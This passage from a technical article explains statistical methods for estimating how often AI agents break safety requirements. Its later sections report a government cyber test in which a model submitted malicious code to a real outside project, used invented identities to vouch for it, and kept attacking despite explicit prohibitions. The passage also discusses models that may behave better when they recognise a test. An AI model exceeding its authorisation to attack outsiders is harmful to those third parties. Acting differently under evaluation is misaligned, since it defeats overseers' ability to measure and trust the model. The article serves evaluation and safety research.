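Runs on different prompts can also fail together because they share an environment. Suppose 1,000 runs are split evenly across five machines, and an earlier run on one machine left the home-directory variable pointing to the wrong place. Many of the 200 runs on that machine might then delete the wrong files. These failures are evidence that the agent fails in that situation, but they are not independent evidence of how often the situation arises. A tester can prevent this by starting every run from a fresh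 copy of the environment. Network outages and broken software packages can still affect many runs at once, so it also helps to spread the runs over different days and record when and where each one took place.

If the company updates the agent halfway through a test, no single violation rate applies to all the runs. The tester should record the version with each run and normally start again after an update. The betting test described earlier can continue across updates, because if every version meets the 1% limit, the expected multiplier is never above 1 and the false alarm probability stays at or below 5%. If the stake reaches 20, the tester can conclude that at least one version exceeded the limit, but not which one. After an update to a language-model judge, its old error rates may no longer apply.

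The server that runs the model adds randomness of its own. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the run may then differ. A model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. One run without a violation at that setting doesn't prove that the prompt is safe, and results from a test when the server is quiet may not hold when it is busy.

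Ten runs on a prompt may also be ten copies of one run if the server returns a stored answer or the software reuses the same random seed. With ρ = 1, the 1,000 runs provide only as much information as 100 independent runs. Long identical transcripts are a sign of such copying, at least when the temperature is well above zero.

### Testing many requirements at once

An operator might test the agent against 50 requirements, covering deletions, leaked passwords, unapproved purchases and so on. If the agent complies with all of them and each test has a 5% false alarm probability, the expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, even if all the tests use the same transcripts.

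Younes and Simmons consider how to test whether several requirements all hold. They divide the allowed probability of a miss by the number of requirements but leave the false alarm probability, α, unchanged for each test, because they treat α as the probability that a rejected requirement is true. With α at 5%, a compliant system can therefore fail the combined test much more than 5% of the time.

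The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj uses in AgentAssay, does protect such a system:

1. Sort the 50 p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with 5%/50, or 0.1%. If it is higher, stop without declaring any violation.
3. Otherwise, declare that requirement violated and compare the next p-value with 5%/49, the one after that with 5%/48, and so on. Stop at the first one that is too high.

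Suppose the three lowest p-values are 0.0003, 0.0018 and 0.004. The first is below 0.001, so the operator can declare that violation. The second is above 5%/49, or about 0.00102, so the procedure stops there and the operator can't declare the second or third violation, although either p-value would look convincing on its own.

To see why this works, suppose the agent complies with k of the 50 requirements. Before the first false alarm, the procedure can have rejected only the other 50 − k, so the limit at that point is at most 5%/k. Each of the k compliant requirements has at most a 5%/k chance of producing a p-value that low, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are dependent.

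The correction makes real violations harder to detect. With 100 runs and a 1% limit, the first rejection takes six failures instead of four, so the chance of catching an agent that fails 2% of the time falls from 14% to 1.5%. The operator can make up for this by doing more runs or testing fewer requirements.

Trying several judges creates the same problem, because an operator who keeps the judge that gives the preferred verdict has in effect run several tests. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a separate set of labelled runs, or applying a correction if the same labels must serve both purposes.

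## Rare violations and tests that find no failure

Suppose the coding agent completes 520 test runs without a forbidden deletion. An agent that makes such a deletion in 1% of runs has only a 0.5% chance of completing all 520 without one, while an agent that does so in 0.1% of runs has a 59% chance. The result is therefore strong evidence against a violation rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

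### The rule of three

A *clean result* is a test in which no run failed. To find which rates it rules out at the 5% level, set the probability of a clean result equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The exact version is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. For 520 clean runs, the exact bound is 0.57%, so the test does not rule out violation rates up to that level.

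The same equation gives the number of clean runs needed to exclude a given rate. Excluding 1% takes 299 runs, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over it. Excluding 0.1% takes 2,995, and each further tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as many runs.

The bound assumes a single planned test. Suppose an agent violates the requirement in 1% of runs, and after each failed 299-run test its developer makes a change that doesn't help and tests again. Each test has a 5% chance of finding no violations, so the chance that at least one of 14 tests finds none is about half. A judge that misses violations also weakens the bound. If it misses 10% of them, the upper bound after 520 runs without a flag rises from 0.57% to 0.57% / 0.9, or 0.64%.

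A test can also find no violations because the agent did nothing. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for buyers who can run control software but can't inspect it. A run fails if the software breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, so stopping early doesn't help it pass.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's opinion about two competing violation rates. (A red team is a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour.) Call the higher rate u and the lower one ru, where r is between 0 and 1. A clean result in n independent runs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

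Λ = ((1 − u) / (1 − ru))ⁿ.

If 520 runs produce no violations, the likelihood ratio Λ for a violation rate of 1% against 0.5% is 0.073, so the odds in favour of 1% fall by a factor of about 14. For 0.1% against 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

For small rates, ln Λ is close to −nu(1 − r). If the tester wants Λ to be at most τ and can afford at most N runs, a clean result can achieve this only if

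u ≥ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)), approximately.

Kaur's example uses N = 100,000 and τ = r = 0.5, which gives a boundary of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000. For failure rates below that, even 100,000 runs without a failure can't halve the odds. The algebra is right, and the choice of r matters little, since comparing the higher rate with a system that never fails (r = 0) lowers the boundary only to about one in 144,000.

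Kaur sets τ according to how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely before testing, τ should be 0.01. Reaching that value takes 915 clean runs when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Few systems would produce the failure-free runs that the formula requires. An agent with the lower failure rate of 0.5% has only a 7% chance of completing 520 runs without a failure, so a rule that requires zero failures would reject most such agents. A test that allows some failures, such as Wald's, makes better use of the same runs.

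### One failure against none

If exactly one of the n runs fails, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of (1/r) × ((1 − u) / (1 − ru))ⁿ⁻¹. For 520 runs and rates that differ twofold, the two results compare as follows:

| Rates compared | No failures | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.8 to 1 for the lower |
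| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |

A single failure and a clean result carry equal weight when nu(1 − r) = ln(1/r) − nu(1 − r), which gives u = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)). For 520 runs and r = 0.5, that rate is 0.13%. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below this rate and weaker evidence above it.

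Kaur's abstract presents this as a clean result outweighing a failure, which is easy to misread. One failure in 520 also favours the lower rate once the higher rate is above about 0.27%, because the higher rate would usually have produced more failures. The two results favour different rates, with the clean result being stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

### Tests that separate good systems from bad

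The formula for Λ also covers tests in which an expert attacks the system. In that case, u becomes the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe system, and ru the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful attack divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 answers without a failure for the same effect. If the probabilities are 90% and 85%, five unsuccessful attacks together divide the odds by only 7.6, because attacks would usually succeed against an acceptable system too.

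These percentages are invented, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report the real ones. To measure the 90%, a tester has to try the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, the tester must count them as one attack because they aren't independent.

Unclear units also make the results of ordinary tests ambiguous. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. If a prompt was counted when any of its responses was harmful, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response would then be between 0.24% and 1.2%, which could be below or above a 1% limit.

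Kaur also audited eight published test suites, using only their sizes and a set of assumed failure rates. If a model fails 1% of the time, a suite needs 299 items to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight are that large, but none is large enough for a failure rate of 0.1%. At that rate, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would find no failures 59% of the time, and the largest suite, with 2,100 items, would find none 12% of the time. Showing that one model fails half as often as another is harder. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

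The audit considers only the suites' size, so it doesn't rank them by quality. Two of them don't measure harmful answers. For XSTest, Kaur counts the 250 safe prompts, which check for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although many share templates. A result with no failures also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts from two of the suites were at least three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

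### Making failures common and correcting for it

A tester who can read token probabilities doesn't have to wait for a rare failure. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws outputs from a different model, the *proposal*, that fails often, and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the tested model and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. Then

p = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x),

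where both sums run over the failing outputs. The second sum is the average of the *weight* P(x)/Q(x) over outputs drawn from the proposal, with harmless outputs counted as zero. The tester can therefore estimate p by averaging those weights, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the tested model can.

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a total probability of 0.001:

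| Output | Tested model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.4999 | 0.0016 |
| Failure B | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| No failure | 0.999 | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 0.5 | counts as 0 |

With the balanced proposal, about 50 of 100 samples fail. The estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

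The lopsided proposal fails just as often but gives much worse estimates. In 99% of tests with 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is around 0.0008. In the other 1%, a single B with weight 2 raises the estimate to about 0.021, 21 times the true value. The estimates still average 0.001 over many tests, but no single test is likely to come close. When B is missing, nothing looks wrong, because all the observed weights are equal.

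Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources of error in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If a share f of the proposal's N samples fail, the squared relative standard error is (1 − f + D) / (fN), where D measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of failures. D is 0 for the balanced proposal and about 200 for the lopsided one, which therefore needs 400 times as many samples for the same error. The researchers warn that a large D can't be detected from the observed weights if the missing failures are never sampled.

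This makes importance sampling better at showing a violation than at showing compliance. A low estimate may mean only that the proposal missed the main way of failing. A very high estimate is stronger evidence because the estimate is never negative and its average is p. If p is at most θ, the chance that the estimate reaches 20θ is therefore at most 1 in 20. An estimate 20 times the limit thus shows a violation with a false alarm probability of at most 5%, however widely the weights vary, provided the tester chooses the proposal and the number of samples beforehand. If the estimate is only slightly above the limit, the tester needs some assurance that no large weights are missing.

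### Rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method on five small open models: two versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. They began by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

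To build a proposal, they found a direction in each model's activations associated with refusal and partly removed it, so that the model complied more often. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but makes the importance weights vary more. They therefore let the proposal mix in the original model's token probabilities at each step, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on 10% of the requests and used one proposal per model for all requests.

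With 1,000 weighted samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of about 10⁻⁴. The comparison is weakest at those rates. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimates from ordinary sampling are very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, and a request with a rate of 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of being left out.

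An occasional mistake by the judge can make such an estimate far too high. Suppose the tested model refuses 99.99% of the time and the proposal refuses half the time. Refusals then have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 samples, the error adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true violation rate of 0.0001.

The wording of a request greatly affected how often a model gave a harmful answer. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of almost every request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. They checked the general pattern by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their worst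 paraphrases. A low rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence that a system meets a requirement covering every input.

### Later tests of the method

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tried the method on three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each time and five repetitions. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would carry as much information:

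| Type of request | Rate from 10,000 ordinary samples | Share of proposal's samples that failed | Effective sample size | Error of average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 5.9 | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 129% |

These results are poor, since a single set of 1,024 ordinary samples would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62%. But the proposal in this experiment hardly failed more often than the model itself, so it lacked the main feature that makes importance sampling work. The experiment shows that a badly fitting proposal can be worse than ordinary sampling, but it doesn't show that importance sampling fails when tuned well.

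Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of failure without using a proposal. Their method starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in the groups more likely to fail, dividing their probability among the copies, and drops some of the others, passing their probability to those that remain. The estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor. Because the answers still come from the tested model, the tester can reuse them if the definition of a failure changes. By contrast, when one experiment widened the definition, reusing answers from two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low.

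The best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling in a test on a small story-writing model with a failure rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Estimates from separate runs still had a standard deviation larger than the failure rate. The researchers report average errors as low as 1%, but they measured those errors against a reference value based on about 13 failures in a million samples, which is uncertain by about 28%.

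Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as 10⁻⁹ by training the proposal, adjusting the model's own weights until the failure became common. Most of the failures they studied were appearances of a particular word or word fragment in a short text, because they could calculate the true rates of these separately. On GPT-2 Small, they tested 60 events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. After they used 38,400 samples to train each proposal, another 128 samples typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. An error that large doesn't matter if the rate is 1,000 times the limit. Training requires a signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing, which is easy to define for a single word. For a destructive deletion, they suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command.

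*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) samples adaptively among a model's internal activations because standard rare-event methods are hard to apply directly to text.

### Forecasting the riskiest inputs

A requirement of "at most 1% on every input" can fail because of an input that no tester has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict the highest violation rate among many more inputs. They estimate the violation rate for each test input and look at how the highest rates grow with the number of inputs. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest rate by a constant factor.

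For example, suppose that one test input in 100 has a rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it reaches 2.67 at one input in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000, which are rates of 0.2% and 1.7%. We would then expect 100,000 inputs to include one that breaks the 1% limit.

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest rates in a test of 100 to 1,000 inputs and forecast the worst rate among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the data.

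Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst rate would exceed 50%. All the forecasts depend on later inputs coming from the same distribution as the test inputs, which won't happen if attackers adapt to the model.

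Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the rates for such forecasts. In their experiment, they used estimated rates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to accurately predict the worst rates among the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting for new requests, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups. They also used the observed distribution of rates without fitting a trend, so their method can't predict a rate higher than the highest one observed.

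A forecast that some input will exceed the limit gives the operator a reason to keep searching, but it doesn't identify that input. The violation remains unproven until someone finds an input whose own rate exceeds the limit.

### Proving most cases safe and sampling the rest

For ordinary software, a tester can reduce the number of runs by proving that most inputs are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor whose inputs are usually small numbers. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, proves that the monitor works for every input below 50, which covers 99.4% of use. The solver can't determine whether the monitor works for the rest, so the tester samples only inputs of 50 or more. If the tester sampled from all inputs, only about one in 175 would be that large.

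If the unproven inputs have a total probability w, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3w/n on the overall failure rate after n clean runs on them. Showing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ takes three billion clean runs by sampling alone, three million if w is one in 1,000, and 3,000 if w is one in a million.

Ray and Thakkar's tool decides after each step whether more proof or more sampling would narrow the interval faster. On 126 standard test programs, it found the exact failure rate for 59, while a proof-only version found it for 51. The tool's typical margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for proof alone. Sampling alone had a smaller typical margin, 0.05 points, but never found the exact rate. It also used the Wilson interval, which can be unreliable when failures are rare.

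The tool can't analyse a language model. It handles programs that do arithmetic on whole numbers, with a known distribution of inputs, and no solver can follow the billions of calculations behind each token. But the code around an agent is ordinary software. Suppose an operator proves that the coding agent can't delete anything unless it issues one of a few commands, and 3% of runs contain such a command. The judge then needs to examine only those runs. The operator still has to carry out every run, because nobody knows in advance which ones will contain such a command. The 3% is also an estimate, and its error adds to the uncertainty.

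The approach works much better for short answers from a model whose token probabilities the tester can read. In the toy example of a model that writes a shell command, the search found a violation rate of at least 17% but left 25% of the probability unsettled, so the rate could be above or below a 30% limit. A tester could resolve this by sampling only from the unsettled part, picking unfinished answers in proportion to their probability and having the model complete them. Five samples without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that part is below about 45%, and so that the overall rate is below 17% + 25% × 45%, or about 28%. For long answers, the search leaves nearly all the probability unsettled, so the tester would need almost as many samples as without it.

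## What a single failure shows

In a planned test, testers count the clean runs as well as the failures. People discover many failures in other ways. A user complains that an agent deleted a folder, or a researcher searches for a week before finding a request that makes the agent misbehave. Nobody reports the runs in which the agent behaved correctly, so the failure rate is unknown.

One confirmed deletion, however it was found, refutes the rule that the agent never makes such deletions. If the rule instead limits the deletion rate to 1%, whether on one named input, on average or on every input, the deletion shows only that the rate is above zero, which can also be true of a compliant agent.

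If the deletion happened in a planned test of n runs, it also gives a lower bound on the agent's violation rate, θ. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is below 5% when θ is less than about 0.05/n. One failure in 100 runs therefore rules out rates below about 0.05% at the 5% level, just as 100 clean runs would rule out rates above about 3%. The failure is strong evidence that the agent exceeds a limit of one in 10,000, but almost no evidence that it exceeds a limit of 1%.

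The relevant number of runs is often unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In all four, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Neither three in 141,000 (one in 47,000) nor four in 481 million (one in 120 million) is the violation rate, because the denominator should be the number of runs with the configuration error. The first stage of the larger scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

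A failure reported without the total number of runs can still help a tester decide where to look. In the earlier example, disk-space requests made up 1% of all requests and failed 20% of the time, so they accounted for 53% of the failures. If the tester picks a failing run at random and repeats its request, the agent fails again about 11% of the time on average, compared with 0.38% for a random request.

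### Searching for a bad input

A tester who searches for a bad input does by trial and error what a model checker does by calculation when it looks for the worst scheduler. The tester's proof is an input plus enough failures in a stated number of runs on that input, instead of a scheduler and a set of failing paths. The tester can find the input by any means, including luck.

If the tester replies to the agent during the run, the scheduler is a strategy rather than a single prompt, and the tester repeats the test by following the same strategy again. The strategy can be random, as when another language model plays the attacker. If the average violation rate over the attacker's random choices is above θ, then at least one fixed set of those choices has a violation rate above θ.

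However, a scheduler can't make the agent's own random choices. A tester who rewrites the agent's earlier reasoning, or starts it halfway through a task it has already handled badly, has fixed part of what the agent would normally sample. The resulting failure rate applies to ordinary use only if users can put the agent in the same position.

### Confirming the violation on fresh runs

A tester who estimates an input's violation rate from the same runs that singled it out will overestimate the rate. Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on each of 1,000 inputs, and the agent has a 1% chance of failing on each run, which is within the limit. Each input has only a 0.43% chance of producing two or more failures, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 1,000 inputs will, and that input will appear to have a violation rate of 20% or more.

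The remedy is to choose the input and then test it on fresh runs. If two or more failures in 20 fresh runs count as a violation, the false alarm probability is 1.7%. If the input's true failure rate is 20%, the test has a 93% chance of confirming the violation. The test adds only 20 runs to the search's 10,000 and gives an estimate of the failure rate without the selection bias. If the tester retests five inputs, each needs a stricter test, as when testing several requirements.

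The tester could instead use the original runs and correct for having tried 1,000 inputs. An input would then need at least four failures in its ten runs, and an input with a true failure rate of 20% has only a 12% chance of failing that often.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt. A requirement meant to stop persistent attackers should therefore specify a number of attempts.

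The 63% figure assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. In an earlier example, the agent failed half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others. Repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would then give only a 2% chance of seeing a failure, while using a new prompt each time would still give a 63% chance.

The number of attempts also affects what testers conclude about a model's abilities. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack exercise in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If the success rate on the second exercise is 30%, a single attempt would probably fail, but ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. One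 success refutes the claim that the model can't do the exercise, but the success rate is still uncertain after ten attempts, with a 95% interval from 7% to 65%.

### An incident in a government test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well agents could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

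Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises the company's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then decided that a machine in the exercise would download software from a certain public project. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to it and invented people to vouch for the code. An outside developer warned the maintainers, who didn't accept the code, and the run ended when the model used up its token budget. AISI says its investigations have found no resulting real-world harm.

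The Institute reviewed all the runs, so we can estimate how often each model failed. Mythos 5 failed in nine of 43 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 10% to 36% for its violation rate in this test. The interval is rough because the runs weren't all alike. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the test used two types of simulated network and that only some runs had the faulty instructions. The only other failing run was one of 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives an interval of 0.07% to 15%. That single failure is not enough to tell whether Sol's rate is above or below 1%.

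The rates also apply only to the test's conditions. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber operations.

### Replaying the worst run

Both organisations replayed the worst run without internet access, with a language model simulating the responses to the agent's commands. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. When a long run fills the context window, the agent continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words, such as "personas", which referred to real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. They ran 25 replays at each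 of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

| Replay of Mythos 5 | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from early points | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% |
| Anthropic, from early points | Its earlier reasoning now noted that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, from the middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
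| Anthropic, from the middle or late in the attack | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
| AISI, just before the code submission | 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| AISI, just before the code submission | 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the number of replays behind Anthropic's percentages, so readers can't calculate uncertainty intervals for them.

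The replays are fresh runs, so they can confirm that the original attack wasn't an extremely rare accident. Even the three attacks in 25 replays with the explicit prohibition would be enough to show a violation of "at most 1% on every input", if that situation counts as an input, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.2% chance of failing three or more times in 25 runs. But the judge in these replays also counted preparations for an attack, so the rate of completed attacks could be lower.

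Replays also help find the decisive step. Anthropic's edit to the early reasoning cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%, which is good evidence that failing to consider the harm contributed to the decision to attack. Similar information made little difference once the attack was under way, and Anthropic suggests the model had built up a kind of momentum. This fits AISI's results, since its replays also began late, after Mythos 5 had approached the maintainer.

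Asking the model questions was a poor way to predict its behavior. Once the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking when the researchers let it continue the task.

None of these percentages is an overall violation rate, because each replay starts from a position that most runs may never reach. If 5% of runs reached the early points and 83% of those went on to attack, they would contribute about four percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic found that newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, but their starting positions were even more artificial because they were continuing from work that Mythos 5 had done.

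To find out whether the problem was wider, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran each model two to five times on each. The figures are the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
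| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the context window before reaching the turn limit. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% if all 300 runs are independent, but about 3% if the three runs of each scenario always turn out the same way.

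The failure rate depends heavily on the choice of scenario. Mythos 5.1 made one such attempt in 300 runs here and began the attack in at most 13% of Anthropic's replays of the July run. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites another Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The three tests define failure differently, but the newer model did better in all of them.

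### Models that recognise a test

The newer models also said more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to their lower attack rates, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they knew they were being evaluated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that if models can tell when they are being evaluated, test results alone are a weaker basis for policy.

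A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement test recognition could explain. If a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and it recognises the test in a share s of runs, its attack rate in the other runs is the measured rate divided by 1 − s. On this assumption, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test in more than 99% of runs to be as dangerous as Mythos 5 in the rest. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be about 3%. That is far below the 60% for Mythos 5 but still over a 1% limit, so the measured rate could hide a violation.

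Testers can't measure s just by reading what the model writes. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Even so, excluding the runs in which a model mentions a test wouldn't reliably exclude every run in which it suspected one. Replays that differ only in how realistic they look would provide better evidence.

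A model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people, which can bias the result in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated when they were real, often for bad reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

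### Whether one failure is enough to act on

Some people treated the July incident as enough reason to act. Forkast reports that Ted Lieu, a US congressman, said it added significant urgency to passing the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic also responded to a small number of cases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

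AISI said that the incident "should be interpreted with caution and nuance", according to The Record, and acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* says that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but are easy enough to set up to run an attack.

These views often concern different requirements. One failure was enough to break an evaluator's rule that no test may ever affect outsiders. AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. A limit on how often a commercial product attacks outsiders applies to the average over ordinary use with safeguards on, so 43 runs under other conditions are very weak evidence about whether a product meets it. Anthropic says its commercial safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but showing this would require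 testing them.

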